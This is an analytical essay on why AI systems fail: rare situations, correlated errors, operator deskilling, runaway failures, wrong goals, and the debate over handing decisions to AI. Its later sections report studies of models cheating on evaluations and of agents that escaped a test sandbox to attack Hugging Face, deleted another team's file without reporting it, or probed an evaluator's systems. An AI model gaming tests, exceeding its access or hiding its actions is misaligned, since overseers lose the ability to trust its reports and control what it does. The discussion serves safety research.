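Training removes common errors first, because a system learns mostly from the situations it meets often. Suppose a company trains a program to drive, and then compares its errors over 10 million miles with those it made before training:

| Situation | Times it occurs | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
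| Roadworks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Flooded street | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 101,005 | 7 |

Training has removed more than 99.99% of the errors. Flooded streets accounted for about one error in 20,000 before training, and now account for five in seven of the errors that remain.

Some rare situations do little harm, as when a car stops for a man in a chicken costume. But floods, fires and earthquakes are both rare and dangerous, and they tend to weaken other protections at the same time. A flood that traps a car, for example, may also delay the ambulance. An opponent can also create a rare situation on purpose, as the attackers did with KataGo's rings.

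In November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo taxis got stuck and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused its service there, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo's crash record could have given little warning of this, because its cars drive only a tiny share of their miles in floods, and a stranded car that hits nothing doesn't count as a crash.

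Developers can deliberately expose a system to rare situations, for example by driving a car through thousands of simulated floods or through real water on a closed track. This helps only with situations somebody has thought of, and a simulated flood may differ from a real one in a way that matters.

They can also withdraw a system when conditions exceed what it can handle. Later in November, Waymo suspended rides before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). But this doesn't work when an emergency is unforeseen or the service has to keep running. A hospital that relied on AI could hardly switch it off at the start of an epidemic, when the cases would be least familiar and the need for help greatest.

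### Flaws that every copy shares

Since the late 1960s, a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight has roughly halved every decade. The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a terrible exception.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so false readings from that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. All MAX planes together had made about 500,000 flights, so the rate was four fatal crashes per million flights, many times the rate for earlier 737s.

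MCAS was not AI, but it gave every 737 MAX the same weakness, so the first crash was evidence that all of them were at risk. The two planes failed at different times because a separate sensor fault triggered each crash. Regulators let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Copies can also fail at the same moment. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its height, and Waymo's taxis froze mid-ride across the city, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the cause. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally request confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that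 day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some added to the congestion while they waited.

Each car's request for confirmation may have been sensible on its own. Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute. If ten cars send requests at once, none of them waits long, but if 500 do, the last will wait 50 minutes. Testing the cars one at a time would never reveal this problem. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

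Using AI systems from several companies may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

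Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose many of the same ones. The figures also cover only questions both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models fail on the same question. But the agreement is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

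The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case good human recruiters would have rejected them too. But applying to more firms would help a suitable applicant much less than it should.

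The best protection is a check that fails for different reasons than the system it checks. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from two sensors and does nothing if they disagree strongly. A hospital could check an AI's diagnosis with a blood test, which would be more independent than a second AI reading the same notes.

Companies can also test how a whole fleet behaves in an emergency. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that if a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might cut power, block roads and bring down the phone network that remote staff use to help the cars.

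### Trust that grows with success

A good record also leads people to give a system more important work. Suppose an AI approves refunds of about £100 and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Because of that record, its employer lets it approve loans of £10 million, and by then it has improved and gets only one in 10,000 wrong. If each error loses the full amount, the average loss per decision has risen from 10 pence to £1,000. The AI may still be worth using, since a good loan earns far more than a correct refund. But its record with refunds is very weak evidence of how well it judges loans.

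Waymo's move onto freeways is a milder example. The company built its safety record on city streets, then began carrying passengers on freeways, where crashes happen at much higher speeds. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three had driven into an active construction closure and another had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break.

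Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also stopped using freeways in every other city (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The regulator could act this quickly partly because the taxis could still use ordinary streets. Taking authority back from an AI that ran something essential would be much harder.

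Some people argue that even a superintelligence would keep making serious mistakes, because it would keep taking on harder work:

1. People and machines learn how to do things largely by trying and failing.
2. However capable an AI becomes, there is always a harder problem that it has not mastered.
3. An AI that moves on to harder problems will therefore keep failing at the limit of its ability.
4. A superintelligence's hardest projects could be enormous, so its failures could be too, and people might not recognise them in time.

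A superintelligence might, for example, try a physics experiment far beyond human understanding and kill everyone by accident. On this view, it would be dangerous even if it meant no harm.

The first step is too strong, because knowledge can replace a great deal of trial and error. Schools and books save people from repeating earlier generations' failures, and existing data may contain many answers that nobody has worked out yet. Simulation can replace still more. A simulated liquid may contain millions of identical molecules that follow the same rules, so an AI would need relatively few measurements to get the simulation right. It could then test its plans in the simulation first.

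People who accept the argument reply that most theoretical knowledge came from trying things, so a radically new project would have little to draw on. Nobody could use a full simulation to find out whether a more intelligent AI was safe to build, either, because the simulation would itself be a more intelligent AI.

There may always be a harder problem, but the third step depends on someone choosing to attempt it, and an AI that understood the danger might refuse. Hard problems are not necessarily dangerous either, since a failed proof of a theorem harms nobody. So the argument gives good reason to expect a superintelligence to make mistakes, but much less reason to expect those mistakes to be disastrous.

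An AI that makes mistakes could still overpower people. Humans make serious errors too, as Andrew Wiles did in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but such errors don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. An AI might even be brilliant at engineering and poor at strategy. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that AIs only moderately better than people could defeat humanity because of humanity's incompetence.

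The practical remedy is to extend a system's authority only when evidence from the same kind of work supports it. The employer in the example could start with loans of £10,000 and raise the limit once enough borrowers had repaid them. This is slow, because a borrower may not default on a five-year loan until the fifth year. A competitor who doesn't wait may take the business.

### People who can no longer take over

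People can limit the damage from an AI's errors only if they notice them and know what to do. If people get worse at this, harm can rise even as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its operators catch 90 of them, leaving ten that do harm. Ten years later, the AI makes only 50, but the operators are out of practice and catch just 20, so the number that do harm triples to 30.

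*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why this can happen. An operator who takes over from a machine needs manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting the target. But physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them.

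Inner Airmanship (2018), a pilot's blog, quotes two of the paper's ironies. The first is that designers try to remove operators they consider unreliable, but designers' own errors are a major source of trouble. The second is that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks will often be the hardest. If an AI reads 990 of a doctor's 1,000 scans, the doctor may have to read the ten most puzzling ones with only a hundredth of the practice they would otherwise have had.

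The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied examinations done without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced it (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards (Sánchez 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

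According to Rogelberg (2025), Marcin Romańczyk said the result surprised him and suspected that doctors had come to rely on AI too much. But comparing two periods can't establish this, because the later patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

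A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
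|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish figures amount to a 27% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss that large, although the two studies counted different growths. But AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes the results of another study as reassuring too. It is still uncertain whether AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy.

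People can also keep a skill but fail to use it. Sánchez reviews experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when an AI gave them a wrong suggestion. Even doctors trained in how AI works followed the bad advice.

Regular practice without AI would help preserve doctors' skills, and hospitals could measure their unaided performance to see whether it was slipping. But patients lose the AI's help during that practice. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in nearly eight more patients out of every hundred. A doctor could instead reach a conclusion before looking at the AI's answer, then check carefully wherever the two disagree. This would give the doctor practice without depriving the patient of the AI's help. Sánchez suggests a similar approach, but acknowledges that nobody has shown it improves results for patients.

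None of this helps when an AI is doing something that no person could do. If KataGo broke down in the middle of a game, nobody could take over and play as well. In such cases, the backup has to be another machine or a way of stopping safely.

### Failures that spread too fast to stop

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems affect each other in ways that nobody foresees, so several small faults can combine into a large one. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that each step follows the last too quickly for people to step in. In a power grid, for example, when a line fails, its load shifts at once to other lines and may overload them too.

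The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in this way on 1 August 2012. Someone had forgotten to copy new software to one of its eight trading servers, and obsolete code on that server kept sending orders to buy and sell shares after customers' orders had been filled. The American financial regulator, the SEC, found that within 45 minutes the system had turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made the obsolete code run on those as well.

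Knight had time to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, another of its systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and the SEC found that nobody at Knight acted on them that day.

The average trade did little damage. The total was huge because the program traded so fast and people took so long to stop it:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss per minute} \times \text{minutes until someone stops it}$$

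If something had stopped the orders after one minute, the loss would have been about $10 million, assuming it built up evenly. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight had a risk-monitoring tool. But the firm had not connected it to the system that sent the orders, so nothing halted trading automatically when Knight passed its limits. An automatic cut-off is effective because it acts as fast as the machine, and its designers don't have to know in advance what will go wrong.

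Perrow doubted that adding safety devices always makes a system safer, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. Stopping as a precaution can also cause trouble: a single robotaxi that stops in the road when unsure is fairly safe, but hundreds doing so can block a city. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, points out that some of the robotaxis that stalled during the San Francisco power cut were blocking other robotaxis. Staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote helpers handle each car separately.

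Even a failure that spreads quickly usually stops at some point. Knight's loss ended the firm's independence but did not bring down the stock market. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures could become correlated if essential institutions depended on the same models. But they add that to permanently end humanity's prospects, a failure would have to spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, and prevent recovery. Society therefore has several chances to interrupt a disaster, as long as the same AI doesn't run all of society's defences.

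### How errors and disasters can fall together

AI systems are also easier to repair because they are copies of each other. After the power cut, Waymo began giving every car more information about outages, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. After the second MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the planes, and Boeing changed MCAS in every plane that returned to service.

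A repair that doesn't work also fails in every copy. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May 2026. The company recalled nearly 4,000 of them, and KQED reports that it was also operating under restrictions and had taken corrective measures. By November, the cars were driving into construction zones again. An update can also introduce a new fault in every copy at once, and Knight's disaster began with a software update.

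Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from a bad update. Suppose new driving software makes a car crash once in every 10,000 days of use. If a company installs it in 10,000 cars and takes a week to notice the problem, it should expect seven crashes. If it first tries the software in 100 cars for 100 days, it should expect only one crash, and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one before the other cars get the update. Waymo expands similarly, testing first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, as Paoletto notes. But a 100-day trial would probably miss a fault that appears only in an earthquake, because one is unlikely to happen in that time.

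Aviation is the best evidence that ordinary errors and disasters can become rarer together. Flying became much safer even though airlines fly thousands of copies of a few designs, computers do much of the flying, and a single crash can kill hundreds of people, all of which ought to make disasters worse. Investigators study accidents and near misses and publish what they find, regulators can ground every plane of one type, and pilots have to practise emergencies in simulators so they can still handle them when the automation fails.

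AI developers could copy many of these practices, but they would have a harder job. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so the lessons of one accident stay useful for a long time, but AI companies often replace their models within months. Aircraft also behave the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting them, whereas AI models can often recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests.

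The aviation industry also learned many of its lessons from crashes, which killed people but left it able to correct its mistakes. Developers could not correct their mistakes after an AI failure that caused ruin, so they would have to prevent such a failure without having seen one before.

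## Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

Knight Capital's loss was an accident that more careful engineering would have prevented. But making a system more skilled does not prevent harm when its goal is wrong, and can make the harm worse.

Whether an action counts as an error depends on whose standard we use. Suppose a hospital trains an AI to shorten its waiting list. The hospital wants people treated sooner, but the training rewards only a shorter list. The AI can shorten the list by filling cancelled appointments, or by finding technicalities that let it remove people.

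| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra patients treated | 100 | 150 |
| Patients struck off untreated | 20 | 600 |
| Total reduction in the list | 120 | 750 |

The stronger AI does more than six times as well by the standard of its own goal. The hospital would much rather have the weaker one, which has the same goal but is bad at finding technicalities. As long as filling appointments is the easiest way to shorten the list, nearly the same actions serve both the AI's goal and the hospital's. This stops being true when the AI becomes skilled enough to find an easier way.

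### Whether intelligence and goals go together

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal (something it pursues for its own sake). Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might be unable to hold a complicated goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would probably have a bad goal, or that all goals are equally likely.

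A chess program shows why the thesis is plausible. The program looks ahead to the positions each move could lead to, scores them, and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will use the same search to lose as fast as possible.

Language models don't have a separate table of scores that someone could reverse, so their skills and goals might be harder to separate. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer more relevant evidence. They trained models on documents describing the models' intended values, then trained them to behave well. Models given different documents could end up with different values even when the later training was identical, so the same examples of good behaviour can teach more than one goal. Greater intelligence may still tend to improve goals, but this result shows that good behaviour in training isn't enough to establish what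 a model's goal is.

### Why fewer accidents can mislead

In the same book, Bostrom warned against a conclusion that people might draw from a long run of success. He imagined AI systems gradually taking over driving and military work. At first they cause some terrible accidents through poor judgement. As they get smarter, driverless cars crash less and military robots kill fewer bystanders, so people reason as follows:

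1. AI systems have caused fewer accidents as they have become more capable.
2. The improvement happened because they became more capable.
3. So still more capable systems will cause even fewer accidents.
4. So the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

The first two steps could be true. Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, and better software is a large part of the reason. But the third step holds only if future accidents will have the same causes as past ones. If the early accidents all came from lack of skill, their disappearance is no evidence about harm from a wrong goal, which may have been too slight to notice while the systems had few options. The fourth step also depends on fewer accidents meaning less harm, which does not follow if the remaining ones are much worse.

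Bostrom's main worry was that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal might behave well during testing because that served its goal. A clean record would then be much weaker evidence about a capable AI than about a clumsy one. Suppose a clumsy AI with the wrong goal misbehaves in one trial in 100. Its chance of passing 1,000 trials is less than one in 20,000, so a clean record is excellent evidence that its goal is right. A more capable AI with the same wrong goal might realise that its makers would retrain it if it misbehaved, and so pass all 1,000 trials. For that AI, a clean record would be equally likely whether its goal was right or wrong, so we would learn nothing about its goal.

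Bostrom's story shows how the inference could fail, but not that it will. In many uses, such as driving within a fixed set of streets, a system may never have an option that serves its goal but not ours.

### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks that many of the standard disaster stories describe an AI too stupid to be dangerous. In one such story, people tell a superintelligence to make everyone happy, and it puts the whole human race on a dopamine drip. Loosemore's own illustration is a gardening AI sent to pick strawberries. Its planning system concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The AI knows that this will produce charcoal, and it can hear the people in the kitchen protesting, but it goes ahead anyway. The objection can be put in steps:

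1. A superintelligent AI would understand what people meant by an instruction, and would know that they would reject an absurd reading of it.
2. It would also know that its reasoning and its programming could contain mistakes.
3. When a plan conflicts with almost everything else the AI knows, the conflict is strong evidence that something has gone wrong in the planning.
4. An AI that carried out the plan regardless would be acting as if its planning system could never be wrong. Loosemore calls this the "doctrine of logical infallibility".
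5. A system that ignored so much evidence would not deserve to be called superintelligent.

Loosemore proposes building AI so that all its information about the world constrains its plans. Thousands of weak constraints together would rule out an absurd plan that one rigid rule had allowed.

Greater capability can prevent some misunderstandings. When the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to design a weight-loss diet, it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, which satisfied every condition he had written down. The program had no information about what vinegar was or how much a person could drink. A system with that information and the goal of helping Dantzig lose weight would have rejected the diet.

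The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. If the gardening AI's goal is to bring the kitchen edible strawberries, a more intelligent AI will see that the flamethrower is a mistake. But suppose training has given an AI the goal of maximising some measurement of pleasure in human brains. The dopamine drip would then be a good way to achieve it. The AI could correctly predict that its makers would be horrified, and even work out that their training had gone wrong, and still have no reason of its own to stop. Similarly, we know that natural selection gave us sexual desire because it led to children, and we use contraception anyway.

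The reply only partly defeats Loosemore's argument, because he could say that nobody would build an AI whose goal is kept separate from its understanding. If an AI uses everything it knows about its makers' intentions to work out what its goal is, then greater understanding will also improve the goal. The disagreement is therefore partly about engineering, and specifically about whether the training methods companies actually use produce AIs that work out their goals this way.

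### What today's models add to each side

Language models have strengthened Loosemore's side of the argument. They interpret instructions with the same general knowledge they use for everything else, so a chatbot asked how to cheer up a lonely grandmother will suggest visiting her, not drugging her. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), a researcher writing for colleagues at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned". Evhub would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those a median human would reach, though it would be close. The essay's main point, however, is that future models could be much harder to align.

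Current models also provide evidence that understanding isn't enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by looking up a published solution. The rate fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

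About three-quarters of the cheating therefore stopped when the models were told clearly what people wanted. Misunderstanding may have caused much of it, as Loosemore would predict, although the threat of failure could also have changed the models' behaviour without changing what they understood. The remaining 8.5% is harder for Loosemore to explain, because those models had been given the rule. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

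*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports something similar in the institute's own cybersecurity tests. In some cases, a model wrote out its reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, and then took the action. This is close to the gap between knowing and wanting that the reply to Loosemore describes. In other cases, models admitted what they had done but described it as allowed, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding.

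### Whether more capable models cheat less

In a broader comparison, the AI security company Gray Swan measured how often agents based on 20 models cheated at ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

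| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models are at the top of this table, so greater skill doesn't have to bring more cheating. But the companies with the best models may also put the most work into training them not to cheat, so the table doesn't show that skill itself reduces cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, for example, but Anthropic could have changed both the model's abilities and its alignment training between the two. The estimates are also imprecise. According to Faisal, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

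AISI compared models from several developers and found no clear trend. It concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, not just on how capable they are.

Another explanation for the low rates is that a capable model has less need to cheat. The most persistent cheating that AISI describes happened when a test was accidentally impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's own systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. If stronger models cheat less only because they find today's tasks easy, they could start cheating again on harder ones.

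Greater skill can also make each act of cheating more harmful. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to beat the test's automatic scorer. Less capable agents with the same aim could not have escaped the test environment.

Testing models one at a time may miss some of the danger. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A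 model that cheats in 1% of solo runs could therefore cheat far more often in a large team, and many of its failures would happen together.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need the good behaviour it learns in training to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model could act against the people it worked for. Training on cases similar to the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic regards this kind of training as risky because it keeps the test from detecting the problem without doing much to solve it.

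Other training carried over much better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing a temptation to misbehave. Training on stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The most effective methods taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others.

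Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a few methods can generalise well while most don't. Bad behaviour can also generalise. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

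Skill might also improve goals indirectly, by making AI better at alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could check their fixes against existing public tests for all ten problems, and no such test would exist for a wrong goal that nobody knew how to measure.

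### Consistent aims or a hot mess

A wrong goal is most dangerous if an AI pursues it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of capable models look like this, or whether the models are just erratic. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one try to the next. Suppose an AI is meant to keep a hospital ward at 20°C. If it always chooses 23°C, its squared error is 9, and all of it is due to bias. If it chooses 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half, its squared error is still 9, but its average is right, so all of the error is due to variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% in the first case and 100%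 in the second.

Several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, attempted science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question.

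In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

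Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against the most frightening version of Bostrom's worry, but most of the tasks had a known right answer, and a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a physics question is probably ignorant, not misaligned. The results also concern the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 80 to 5 and variance from 20 to 10, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 67%, even though it has become both more consistent and more accurate.

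The paper warns that badly designed training could reverse the pattern. As models improve, they may get closer to doing exactly what their training rewarded. Most of their remaining error would then come from any gap between what was rewarded and what the developers wanted. The hospital AI that strikes patients off its list is an example, because more skill makes it pursue the wrong goal more consistently.

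The same calculation could apply to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 4% of Gray Swan's runs. If it had a 4% chance of cheating in every scenario, 96% of its error would be variance. If it cheated every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, the overall rate would also be 4%, but all of the error would be bias. In the second case, the model would be easier to repair once someone found the scenario, but much more dangerous if that scenario came up often in real use.

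### What evidence would show that goals improve with skill

The cleanest test would vary only skill. A company could give models of several sizes the same alignment training, then set each one tasks equally hard for that model, including some it could not finish honestly. If larger models still cheated less, easier work or more careful training could not be the whole explanation.

Researchers should also count separately the cheating that a model recognises as wrong. Suppose a weaker model cheats in 20 tasks out of 100 and recognises this as wrong in five of them, while a stronger model cheats in eight and recognises it as wrong in all eight. Total cheating has fallen by more than half, as Loosemore would expect, but recognised cheating has risen from five tasks to eight. Only a fall in recognised cheating would suggest that the stronger model had better goals. AISI found models unreliable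 when asked about their own cheating, so asking each model to judge another agent's actions in the same situation might work better.

The improvement would have to appear in situations unlike those used in training, and in tests that the models couldn't recognise as tests. Even then, behaviour alone may not be enough, for the reason Bostrom gave. Lindsey's team is developing tools that examine a model's internal activity, partly because capable models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. These tools can't yet reliably tell a model that cares about its users from one that is only avoiding correction. If they could, they would provide evidence that behavioural tests can't, however many the model passed.

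Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, identifies the hardest part of the problem as learning how an AI would behave if it had a real chance of escaping human control. Developers most need to know this, but they can't safely give the AI that chance. They can safely check whether it follows instructions when disobedience would achieve little.

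## Whether better performance is a reason to hand over decisions

Some people believe that once an AI clearly decides better than humans, it is wrong for humans to go on deciding. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, attributed this view to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. For some kind of decision, the evidence shows that an AI does better than people.
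2. Errors in those decisions kill people or do other serious harm.
3. So if people keep making the decisions, they cause harm that they could have avoided.
4. Causing avoidable harm is irrational, or even unethical, unless something important justifies it.
5. Nothing important enough does.
6. So people should let the AI decide.

Proponents of handing over decisions point to driverless cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, people should drive far less, if at all. At the 2013 death rate, American drivers cause about 32,000 deaths a year. If driverless cars halved that rate, each year's delay in switching to them would result in about 16,000 more deaths.

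If self-driving cars turn out to kill fewer people than human drivers do, that is a strong reason to let them drive, because almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and a city that regrets allowing the cars can ban them. But some people extend the conclusion to decisions that are nothing like driving.

### The dispute of November 2026

The most ambitious proposal is to let a superintelligence run society. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes "handoverism" as the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. A developer at a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preference, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists. The blogger Scott Alexander is more enthusiastic, and in a passage Teslo quotes, he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully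 aligned. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish this.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of such a future the industry's "silent consensus". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, presents his own view, not necessarily OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said he despised the consensus and that people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

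Other executives spoke against a handover. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

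Neither of them named Anthropic, but Mills did on 25 November. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions told Mills about a consensus among some employees, who expect people to cede authority to superintelligent AI instead of struggling to keep it, and think this would often be the right choice if they can do so safely. This is second-hand evidence about part of the staff. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

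Amodei answered the same day. In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Constantin (2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". According to Castro, Altman had used the same words about a gradual handover. Amodei's view was "mixed" on letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes him as saying that letting AI do so is clearly desirable in many cases and "will save a lot of lives".

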